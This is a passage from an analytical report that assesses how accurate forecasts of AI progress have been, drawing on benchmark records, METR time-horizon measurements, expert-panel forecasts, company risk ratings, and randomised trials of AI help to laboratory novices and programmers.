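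Some of the outcomes are less certain than they appear in the table. The RE-Bench result comes from Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven problems, and stronger, untested models might have scored higher. OSWorld's developers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, halfway through the forecast period. Epoch AI first recorded the OSWorld outcome as 66.3% and later raised it to 72.6%, which increased the forecasters' apparent error from 6 points to nearly 13. On FrontierMath, the 24% baseline came from OpenAI's own test of o3, whereas Epoch AI's best score for the same model was 18.7%. The question was resolved using Epoch AI's score, so the true baseline was lower than the one forecasters saw.

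Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure contained the outcome.

| Question | Ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87.0% |
| RE-Bench | 86.6% |
| OSWorld | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 76.5% |
| Cybench | 70.0% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | 57.7% |

The benchmark figures average about 81%, close to 80%. (The OSWorld figure may be based on the earlier outcome of 66.3%.) But only about four in ten respondents gave usable ranges, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest. The average also doesn't show that the ranges were too narrow or too low on Cybench, the one benchmark that bears directly on a dangerous capability.

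The 421 respondents were not typical. Of these, 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Expecting fast progress does not seem to have made their benchmark forecasts more accurate. Those who expected such machines by 2030 did slightly worse than those who expected them later, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

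Cotra's results show that forecasters do not always underestimate AI progress. She came third in the survey, and she overestimated every benchmark except FrontierMath, where o3 arrived about a week after she registered her forecast. Her biggest error was predicting that the three companies' annualised revenue would reach about $17 billion, when it reached about $30.5 billion. The median respondent also underestimated revenue.

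### What a risk classification resolves

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings during 2025. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a rise from low to medium for cybersecurity, 65% for a rise from low to medium for model autonomy, and 30% for a rise from medium to high for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. All three ratings rose. (For persuasion, the category that OpenAI dropped, the median was 40%.)

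The three forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% on every question would have scored. Nearly two-thirds of the total penalty comes from the 30% forecast on the biological and chemical question. This is the most relevant error, because the rating in question triggers safeguards against help with weapons. Three questions about one company in one year are still far too few to establish a bias.

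OpenAI's decision is less clear evidence of what its models can do. Under the survey's definition, a model was high-risk if it enabled an expert to develop a novel threat, or if it gave "meaningfully improved assistance" that would let anyone with basic training create a known threat. According to Epoch AI, many forecasters concentrated on the novel threat and rightly thought it unlikely. But the second condition was enough by itself, and it doesn't specify how much improvement is meaningful.

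A developer can also apply the higher rating out of caution, as Anthropic did with CB-1. Suppose a forecaster thought there was a 20% chance that a model would actually meet the definition in 2025. She put the chance that OpenAI would raise its rating at 90% if one did, and at 15%, out of caution, if none did. Her forecast for a raised rating would be 30% (0.20 × 90% + 0.80 × 15%), the same as the survey's median. When OpenAI raised the rating, she should have raised her estimate that a model had met the definition from 20% to 60%, since 18 of the 30 percentage points came from the case where one did.

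On these numbers, there is a 40% chance that no model had met the definition, so her 20% might not have been too low. Another forecaster who thought OpenAI would never raise the rating without proof would have to treat the decision as proof. The 30% forecast was therefore wrong about OpenAI's behaviour, but its error is only moderate evidence that forecasters underestimated what models could do. An increase in the cybersecurity rating has the same weakness as evidence, though it is consistent with the Cybench result, where forecasts were also too low.

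Companies can err the other way by leaving a rating unchanged when a model has become dangerous. A question about ratings would then resolve "no", and forecasters who had foreseen the danger would lose points.

### The expert panel and the length of tasks

The Forecasting Research Institute designed its expert panel, LEAP, to be broader than a survey recruited through a newsletter. Murphy and colleagues chose highly cited AI researchers, prominent economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists, the people governments would be most likely to consult. The median panellist spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. The panel also includes superforecasters and members of the public for comparison. Experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, but where they differed, the experts tended to expect more progress.

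Few of the panel's questions about capabilities had reached their closing dates by December 2026, but events had already made several forecasts out of date. One was about METR's time horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, testers time human experts on software tasks, then fit a curve that predicts how often an AI agent succeeds at each task length. If the curve falls to 80% at tasks that take people two hours, the agent has an 80% time horizon of two hours, even if it finishes those tasks much sooner.

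When the panel's eighth survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, as the Forecasting Research Institute reported.

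Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by 31 December would mean doubling about every seven months, the rate METR (2026) had found for 2019 to 2025 in its original data. By early 2026 growth was clearly faster, and *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's January update, put it at about tenfold a year. At that rate, 1.5 hours in April would become about 7.5 hours by the end of December. The experts' median looks like an extension of the older trend, though they may not have calculated it that way. Their forecast of slower growth was partly defensible, because the same commentary predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027.

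The question doesn't close until the end of December, so this is not yet a miss. But the record can go down only if METR revises an old result, and a further 10% improvement would take it past 3.4 hours.

METR's next figures make it likely that the forecasts were far too slow. In November 2026 it published results from a new set of tasks, many of them much longer. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal 2026), the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length was doubling every 3.6 months. The working week is probably a 50% horizon, METR's usual headline measure. In April the longest 80% horizon was about a third of the longest 50% horizon that METR had reported by the start of the year. A third of a 40-hour week is about 13 hours, and even a fifth is 8 hours. The median expert had given an even chance of an 80% horizon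 reaching 8 hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028.

Cotra's forecast for 2026 also seems to have been too low, although she had expected too much progress on most benchmarks in 2025. At the start of 2026, she gave a median of 24 hours for the longest 50% horizon by the end of the year, and an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours.

The comparison across the two sets of tasks is rough, and the institute will have to decide whether a result on the new tasks counts. METR's numbers have become less certain as tasks have grown longer. In its May update, METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable on the old tasks. For 26 of the 31 longest tasks in the January version, METR had estimated how long people would take instead of timing them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn, in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving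 rapidly*, that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the trend to account for variation in human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error of that size, a measured horizon of 3.1 hours could really be anywhere from about 1.3 to 7.1 hours. The forecast resolves on the published number, so a panellist can score well even if that number is badly off.

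The time a task takes people is also an uneven guide to how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute tasks were nearly as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. A jump in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than a jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. Someone who extends a trend that began with very short tasks could overestimate later progress. But the actual trend sped up, which makes the forecasters' error harder to attribute to the measure.

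### Hard code and hard mathematics

In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the 2026 question will resolve at 33% or higher, even if models do worse on later sets of problems.

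That is a miss, but 33% is only five problems out of 15. A reader commented under the article that the four best earlier models had solved one problem each, and three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 therefore added only two to the problems that some model could already solve. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time. If ten such models took the test independently, there would be about a 39% chance that at least one did so. Forecasters predicting the best score do better if they allow for luck among many attempts, and on a test this small, luck could account for a good part of the error.

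The panel's forecast for FrontierMath has fared worse. In 2025 the median expert expected a score of 75% by 2030 on the benchmark's three easier tiers, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of experts gave a central forecast of 90% or more. After a revision, Epoch AI counts 295 problems in those tiers and 43 in a much harder fourth tier, and it has published two of the 43. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the fourth tier's 41 private problems (97.6%), and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

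A score on the fourth tier can't resolve a question about the other three, and the revision changed the problems forecasters had in mind. But a model that solves nearly all the hardest problems almost certainly solves more than three-quarters of the easier ones. Models seem to have reached that threshold about four years earlier than the median forecast.

The resolution rule matters much more for the panel's most ambitious mathematics question. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved only one. The panel forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, another. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A quarter of experts gave 3% or less for 2027.

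On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The community that maintains Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, certified it the next day. The experts had given this event a 10% chance of happening by the end of 2027, and in the ordinary sense it happened more than a year before that deadline.

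The question could still resolve "no" for 2027. Under Murphy and colleagues' rule, a "yes" requires a credible report from the Clay institute that AI, or people who testify that AI helped them substantially, found a solution. If the claim is only that AI assisted, most of a panel of five specialist mathematicians must also agree that the AI's part was original, important and unlikely without it. Clay's rules require it to wait at least two years after publication before awarding a prize, so it can't award one by the end of 2027, though it could acknowledge a solution sooner.

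Many panellists with low forecasts cited this delay. Suppose one of them thought there was a 30% chance that AI would produce a solution by 2027, and a one-in-three chance that Clay would report it in time. Her forecast would be 10%. Her Brier penalty would be 0.01 if the question resolved "no" and 0.81 if it resolved "yes". Neither score would fairly measure how well she had judged AI's ability at mathematics. Other panellists plainly misjudged that ability. Some wrote that the problems needed creativity beyond existing kinds of AI, or entirely new architectures.

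Forecasts about AI forecasters need the same care. In early 2026 the panel predicted when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark of forecasting questions. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that in July the institute announced probable parity between AI agents and skilled human forecasters, meaning it could not statistically distinguish their results. Parity doesn't resolve the panel's question, which was about when AI would win. Good Judgment complains in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the institute's short summary made the panel's superforecasters sound more bullish about AI than the full report did.

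### Why so many forecasts were too low

Outdated baselines caused some of the error. The FrontierMath forecasts are close to an experiment, because some people answered the AI Digest survey before OpenAI announced o3 and others answered afterwards. The median forecast before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual score, and the median afterwards was about 10% above it.

Outdated baselines don't explain all of the error, however. On SWE-bench Verified, some respondents also started from an old score, 55% instead of about 72%, but the median forecast was still too high. Epoch AI tested the explanation on the revenue question, where the survey had supplied a starting figure of $4.7 billion that was several months old. A better starting figure of $6.4 billion, with growth at the top of the range many respondents expected, would have given a forecast of $19.2 billion. The outcome was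 $30.4 billion, so most of the error remains.

METR needs at least one or two weeks to evaluate a model and doesn't evaluate every model, so even careful forecasters who start from its latest published score are somewhat behind. In the 18 days after the panel's survey opened, the record 80% horizon doubled, mostly because METR published a result, not because AI ability had doubled in that time.

Forecasters also neglected trends, most obviously on Cybench, but the trends have not been stable. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's view that AI probably drove much of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, though METR had no decisive evidence of the cause. A forecast made in mid-2025 by carefully extending the trend would have been too low for 2026. By April 2026 the speed-up in time horizons was visible, so the panel's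 forecast of 3.4 hours is harder to excuse than its 2025 forecasts.

Because forecast errors are correlated, the record also contains less independent evidence than the number of questions suggests. Epoch AI notes that scores on the survey's five benchmarks tend to rise together, and with a correlation of 0.5, those five questions provide about as much evidence as 1.7 independent ones. The periods also overlap, since the Olympiad gold whose likelihood the 2022 forecasters underestimated came in the same year as the AI Digest outcomes. It is fairer to group the evidence into three periods. Forecasts made in 2022 had proved much too low by 2025, forecasts for 2025 were roughly right apart from Cybench and OSWorld, and several forecasts made since mid-2025 already look much too low.

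The evidence from the panel is weaker than even that description suggests. For its score questions, the panel forecasts the best result by some date, and a best result can only rise. A forecast that is too low can therefore be proved wrong years early, but one that is too high can't be proved wrong until the closing date. Suppose an unbiased forecaster predicts ten records for 2030, of which five will turn out too low and five too high. By the end of 2026, a reader might see three of the low forecasts beaten and none of the high ones refuted, and conclude that she always underestimates AI. The panel's errors in each direction can be compared fairly only as its score questions close. This objection doesn't apply to the three benchmark scores from the 2022 tournament or to the AI Digest survey, where every score forecast could as easily be shown too high as too low.

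The choice of tests may push results in the same direction. Researchers build benchmarks from tasks that models can't yet do, and developers then work hard to raise scores on the benchmarks that attract attention. A benchmark that starts near zero also has more room for an upward surprise than one that starts at 70%. The AI Digest results loosely fit this pattern, since SWE-bench Verified had by far the highest starting score and was the only benchmark on which the median forecast was too high. But with only five benchmarks, this could easily be a coincidence, and the final median forecast for FrontierMath, which started lowest, was almost exact.

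If selection were the whole explanation, people who expected faster progress would have overestimated it. Todd finds that the leaders of AI companies were the main group who did, and only slightly. Someone who read their six-month predictions as six to 18 months would have done well. His comparison is informal, and company leaders have private information and a commercial reason to be optimistic. Still, it suggests that more accurate expectations were available at the time and that most forecasters did not hold them.

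Benchmarks also favour the tasks on which AI improves fastest. A computer can check a program or a numerical answer, and developers can use the same kind of check to train their models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also tested models on tasks that need judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Few forecasters have been scored on their predictions about such work, so their tendency to underestimate AI on benchmarks may not extend to it.

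## The record on practical help with dangerous work

Measuring how much a model helps people takes months, so few forecasts of practical help have resolved. For two randomised trials, people made forecasts before they could know the results. One trial studied novices in a biology laboratory and the other studied experienced programmers. In both, forecasters overestimated how much AI would help. The biology result is more puzzling because specialists in that field had recently underestimated how well AI would do on a written test.

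### A virology test that AI passed years early

Most forecasters surveyed by Williams and colleagues thought it would take until after 2030 for AI to match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures troubleshooting. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the best team by April 2025, within months of the survey. AI had probably also reached another of the survey's milestones, giving strong answers to long-form questions about biological threats.

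The forecasters had also estimated how much such a result would raise the risk of a human-caused epidemic. The median expert put the chance of one killing more than 100,000 people in 2028 at 0.3%. If an AI model matched the top team in early 2026, the median rose to 1.5%, and the superforecasters' answers were similar. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, the experts' median was 1.25%.

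That last figure fell back to 0.4% if two kinds of measure were in place. The first was for AI companies to keep their best models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) private and to block jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. The second was a law requiring sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. The experts therefore expected these measures to remove about nine-tenths of the added risk.

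The experts were, oddly, at least as worried by the test score as by the influenza scenario. Half of all non-experts being able to make live influenza is much closer to an attack than a model that troubleshoots experiments well on paper. The gap between 1.5% and 1.25% is too small to mean much in a panel of 46 experts, but the estimate for the test score should arguably have been far lower. Perhaps the experts assumed that a model with such a score would also be a great help in a real laboratory. Or they may have reasoned that if AI passed the test years ahead of their own forecasts, it must be advancing quickly in every respect.

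GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* separately estimates that the yearly risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI raised the share of science graduates able to make pathogens as complex as influenza by ten percentage points and also helped them plan attacks. Six domain experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the estimate gave similar medians. Benchmarks can't show whether AI has had this effect on graduates, because that requires testing people in a laboratory.

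### What 153 novices managed

Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran such a trial in the summer of 2025. Hong and colleagues gave the participants, mostly undergraduates, 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Participants were trained only in safety and in using AI models, and the AI training took four hours, before they were split into groups. They received goals but no protocols, and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The three core tasks were to keep human cells growing, to assemble two plasmids (rings of DNA), and to produce a harmless virus. Participants could try as often as they liked, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

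Four of 77 people finished with AI models, and 5 of 76 finished without them. The table compares these results with the medians Parry and colleagues collected and with what Hong and colleagues assumed when deciding how many people to recruit. The intervals for the two success rates use Wilson's method, a standard one for small counts.

| | Internet alone | With AI models | Difference (percentage points) | Ratio |
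|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 21.6 | 2.1 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 | 2.25 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 | 1.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.79 |
| 95% interval for the result | 2.8% to 14.5% | 2.0% to 12.6% | −9.9 to 6.9 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

The results clearly rule out the typical forecast for the AI group. If 27% of novices with AI models could complete the tasks, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 would be about one in a million. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, the chance would be only 0.4%. The 12% forecast for the internet group can't be ruled out, because at that rate the chance of five or fewer successes among 76 would be about 9%.

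Dropouts don't explain the shortfall, since the success rates among the 128 people who attended nearly every session were 6.3% with AI and 7.8% without. A strict pass mark doesn't explain it either, because the organisers had cut the required amount of virus to a fifth of the original before they knew who was in which group.

The data also exclude the expected benefit if it is measured as a difference in success rates, but not if it is measured as a ratio. Forecasters expected AI to add 15 percentage points, and the upper limit of the interval for the difference is 6.9. But they expected AI to multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is below the upper limit of 2.62 for the ratio. If the true rates were 4% without AI and 9% with it, AI would have more than doubled novices' chances while adding only five points, and the trial's result would not be surprising.

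The trial was too small to detect a benefit of that size. Hong and colleagues calculate that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, because there were so few successes in the internet group. They had planned for about 75 people per group because they expected success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. By a similar calculation, they would have needed about 350 people per group to reliably detect a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

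Other results from the trial suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 69% completed the cell-growing task, compared with 55% in the internet group, and they finished about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, the share of people who reached the step was higher in the AI group. When they combined all the tasks in one statistical model, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing the core tasks by 1.3, with a range from 0.7 to 2.35 and a 78% probability that the effect was positive. However, they built this model after seeing how few people had finished, and the 22 steps are far from independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has usually passed the early ones. A modest benefit is more likely than none, but the trial doesn't establish one.

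### Who was furthest off

The virologists made the largest errors, and the biosecurity experts' medians fell between the virologists' and the superforecasters'. Parry and colleagues consider this order robust, but the statistical support for it is weak. When they repeatedly resampled the forecasters at random, the same order appeared just over three-quarters of the time. Comparing the virologists' forecasts of the AI group's result with everyone else's gives a p-value of 0.065, meaning that a gap at least this large would arise by chance 6.5% of the time if the groups didn't really differ. For the superforecasters against all the domain experts, the p-value is 0.239.

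Parry and colleagues used 12 questions about the trial to identify the 15 most accurate forecasters. Ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none was a virologist. If profession made no difference to accuracy, the top 15 of the 77 forecasters would include no virologist only about 1.5% of the time. This is slightly better evidence that the virologists were less accurate than the others. However, all 12 questions concerned the same trial, so anyone who expected novices to do badly would have done well on most of them.

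The virologists mainly overestimated how well novices would do without AI. They expected 30% to succeed with the internet alone, but only 6.6% did. After years of doing the work, they may have forgotten how hard it is for beginners. They expected AI to raise the success rate by a third, which would have brought the actual 6.6% to 8.8%, well within the interval for the AI group. The superforecasters were nearly right about the internet group but expected AI to double its success rate, which would have brought the actual rate to 13.2%, just outside the interval. The virologists therefore overestimated the proportional benefit of AI less than the superforecasters did. (These ratios compare group medians, so they may not match what a typical member believed.)

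A panel that underestimates how hard laboratory work is will overestimate how many people could already cause harm without AI, while one that expects too much help from AI will overestimate what a release would add. Either mistake can produce the same 40% forecast, so a developer needs to ask for separate estimates of how many people could cause harm without AI and how many more could do so with it.

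### How little the result changed estimates of risk

After learning the result, 65 forecasters again estimated the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%, and among the 15 most accurate forecasters it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

A small change may have been reasonable, because the question covered laboratory accidents and attacks by skilled people as well as by novices. Suppose a forecaster had put the total risk at 0.3%, attributed 0.1 percentage points of it to novices using AI, and expected 27% of those novices to manage the core tasks. If she then learned that only 5.2% had managed them and cut the novices' share in proportion, her total would fall to about 0.22%. Parry and colleagues found that forecasters greatly reduced their estimates of novices' ability to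 make a virus from start to finish, so they had taken the result seriously.

The forecasters also said how the results of a repeat trial in 2026 would change their estimates. If 25% of the AI group succeeded and only 5% of the internet group did, their median probability of an outbreak would be 0.7%, so a fivefold uplift would roughly double the risk they forecast. If half of the participants succeeded, the median would be 1.3%, close to the 1.25% that the earlier panel gave assuming that half of non-experts could make influenza.

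These answers seem hard to reconcile with the forecasters' original estimate of 0.3%. They already expected 27% of the AI group to succeed when they gave that estimate, yet they put the risk at 0.7% if about a quarter succeeded. They may have reasoned that a jump from 5% to 25% in a single year would show AI improving quickly, with two more years of improvement to come before 2028. Or people may react more strongly to a hypothetical result than to their own expectations.

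The virology test suggests the same thing. The earlier panel had forecast that performance like o3's would raise the yearly risk to 1.5%. Parry and colleagues ran their first survey after the institute had published o3's result, and the median was still 0.3%. The comparison is imperfect because the two panels had different members and the later survey defined an outbreak more broadly. But it gives a developer some reason to doubt that experts who say a test result would alarm them will be alarmed when it arrives.

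### Programmers who expected to save time

METR's trial of programmers is relevant to dangerous AI capabilities because faster programming could speed up AI research. From February to June 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. According to *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), economists had predicted that AI would cut the time per task by 39%, machine-learning experts 38%, and the developers themselves 24%.

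Tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed (95% interval from 2% to 39% longer). The forecasts failed more clearly here than in the biology trial, because the interval excludes any time saving. But the result covers only a small group working on code they knew unusually well, where an assistant helps least.

Even after finishing the tasks, the developers still wrongly believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. In the laboratory, novices with AI models lost confidence between the second and eighth weeks that the models were helping them, while those without became more confident that AI would have helped. The novices with AI became more accurate, perhaps because a dead cell culture is easier to notice than time lost correcting a model's code. Most forecasters have never had to rely on a model for the work in question, which may make them especially likely to overestimate how much it helps.

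METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no change, and METR regards both results as unreliable. Many developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI.

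Leaving out such tasks can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts eight of them to nine hours each and the other two to two hours each, saving 24 hours in 100. If she withholds the last two because she doesn't want to do them without AI, the trial will record a saving of only 10%. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than it measured. The experts who predicted 38% for early 2025 were wrong about that period, but the interval for returning developers using the tools of late 2025 just reaches 38%.

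Surveys avoid this problem but again rely on people's own estimates of their gains. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that technical workers gave a median estimate of a threefold increase in speed from AI, and estimated that it made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff, who knew about the gap between perceived and measured gains, reported the smallest increases in value of any group. Respondents also estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial was recording a slowdown. Both could be true, since the survey had different respondents and people can get more valuable work done without finishing each task faster. The trial is still a good reason to discount the survey's figures.

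### Possible reasons for the opposite errors

The forecasts in both trials could have been too high for reasons unrelated to AI. Hong and colleagues cite a study of 100 social-science projects in which forecasters, on average, overestimated how much the treatment would change the outcome. People usually test treatments they expect to work, and forecasters may not allow for how often those treatments do less than expected. If so, the biology forecasts would have been too high even if the panel had judged the models accurately.

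The results for individual tasks don't fit the most popular explanation that does involve AI, which is that tests leave out hands-on skill. Virology questions don't measure whether someone will contaminate a dish, and participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. But if this explanation were right, AI should have helped least with the most physical work, and it didn't. The table compares the task results with the rates that Hong and colleagues assumed beforehand.

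| Task | Assumed, internet alone | Assumed, with AI | Result, internet alone | Result, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing human cells | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a virus | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |

The organisers expected AI to help least with growing cells, which depends on careful handling, and most with assembling DNA, which begins with a puzzle participants can solve on a computer. Instead, AI users had their largest advantage in growing cells and did slightly worse than the internet group at assembling DNA.

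In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to find out what had gone wrong. Before assembling anything, participants had to choose the right fragments from a set of 17. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of those 56 made both plasmids, which suggested that poor manual technique was the main obstacle. But many had requested wrong fragments along with the right ones. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used the wrong fragments and four more used the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, and 12 of them did, a rate of 41% rather than the 21% implied by the original count.

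Wrong advice and lack of skill both held the novices back. The models had often recommended the wrong fragments. If all 60 had used the right fragments and method and succeeded at the 41% rate, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group (32%) would have assembled the DNA. That is double the actual number but far below the 85.5% that the organisers assumed. Even this estimate may be too high, because people able to see through bad advice were probably also better in the laboratory.

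Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that people overrate the skill barrier. They say a beginner can learn techniques such as pipetting and sterile work in days with supervision, or weeks without it, but that diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. The trial partly supports this. More than half of the internet group learned to grow human cells in eight weeks without a teacher. But only 12% produced the virus, so a beginner who has mastered the basic techniques may still be far from finishing the work.

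Novices may also have used the models badly. Hong and colleagues note that 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failing culture might have got them better advice. People who used the models more were not clearly more successful at growing cells, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large benefit from heavy use. The fault was not entirely the users', since Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models of mid-2025 performed poorly when prompts were badly written.

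Novices can use models well when someone else has written the question. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), the computer-based study that found a fourfold gain in accuracy, ten people with backgrounds such as English and philosophy answered multiple-choice and short written questions, while 47 people with scientific or technical training did tasks that required programming. A test question contains the relevant facts and has a definite answer, but a beginner with a cloudy flask has to work out which facts are relevant and may not realise that the model's reply is wrong. This would explain why AI helped novices so much on computer-based tasks and so little in the laboratory, even if the models were good at biology.

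A single mistaken belief could explain both errors. Someone who thinks a model must understand laboratory work to pass the virology test will expect AI to take a long time to pass it, because such understanding is hard to acquire, and will expect a model that does pass to be very useful to a novice. If the test is easier for AI than real laboratory work, AI will pass sooner than this person expects and help novices less. The high risk that experts attached to a test score alone fits this explanation. But different people made the two sets of forecasts, and no one asked them how closely they thought the test and the work were related.

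The two kinds of result also measure different things. A benchmark record is the best score that any model has achieved, while a trial measures how a whole group of users fared, including those who gave up. In the laboratory trial, 25 people left early or missed too many sessions, and they counted as failures unless they had already succeeded. Neither measure is ideal for judging the risk of misuse. If 5% of a thousand would-be attackers could do the work, 50 people would be capable of it, even though most would fail. But the trial's core tasks were easier than a real attack in some ways, because Active Site supplied the laboratory and the materials, and participants never had to join the tasks into one continuous process.

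Two trials are also a small sample. If trial forecasts were as likely to be too low as too high, both would still be too high a quarter of the time. The trials covered beginners doing established laboratory work and programmers maintaining familiar code, but not teams of experts working on something new. A co-author of the biology trial, writing for METR (2026), considers the threat from such teams much harder to study.

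### Newer models

The models in the laboratory trial were about a year and a half old by December 2026, which affects how much anyone should rely on the trial's result when judging a model released now. Their age can't explain why the forecasts were wrong, because the forecasters knew they were predicting the effect of mid-2025 models.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and they expect future trials to find more uplift. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published on the same day in November 2026, introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in which AI agents interpret raw experimental data, including ambiguous images and conflicting observations. These tasks are closer to what a novice needs help with than multiple-choice questions are. But both exercises test models without a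 novice at the bench, so they don't show how much the models would help one in practice, which forecasters misjudged the first time.

No laboratory trial of similar size with 2026 models appears to have come out by early December 2026. According to the METR post, the first one cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Developers released four leading models while it was running. The co-author thinks the main obstacle is finding people who can organise such a trial, since it costs about as much as building a good biology benchmark.

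After seeing the first result, the median forecaster expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if the study were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The forecasters' earlier predictions had been far too high, and these more cautious ones may be too low. Suppose newer models had given everyone the right advice about DNA, and that twice as many people had assembled it and twice as many had completed all three tasks. The AI group's success rate would have been about 10%, close to the forecast for 2030. Better advice on DNA alone could not have raised the rate above 18%, the share of the group who produced the virus, so reaching the original forecast of 27% would also have required AI to help much more with producing the virus.

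A repeat study of the same size would probably not settle the question. If the true rate were 7%, a group of 77 could easily produce two to ten successes, or 3% to 13%, a range that includes the 11% forecast for 2030.

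## Whether known errors can be corrected

When a panel's forecasts have usually been too low, the simplest remedy is to raise its next one by the amount that would have corrected the earlier ones. Analysts often make this shift in log-odds, the natural logarithm of an event's odds. Adding a fixed amount to the log-odds multiplies the odds by a fixed factor and can never push a probability above 100%. For example, adding 1.1 triples the odds, so a forecast of 25% (odds of 1 to 3) becomes 50% (odds of 1 to 1).

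Domain experts in the 2022 tournament gave the four AI outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, when well-calibrated forecasts should have averaged about 50%. Tripling their odds would have roughly corrected this error. The table applies the same correction to the typical forecast in the laboratory trial of novices.

| Forecast | Original | With tripled odds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 45.0% | Happened |
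| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 50% | Happened |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 69.8% | Happened |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 22.0% | Happened |
| Share of novices with AI models completing the core tasks | 27% | 52.6% | 5.2% |

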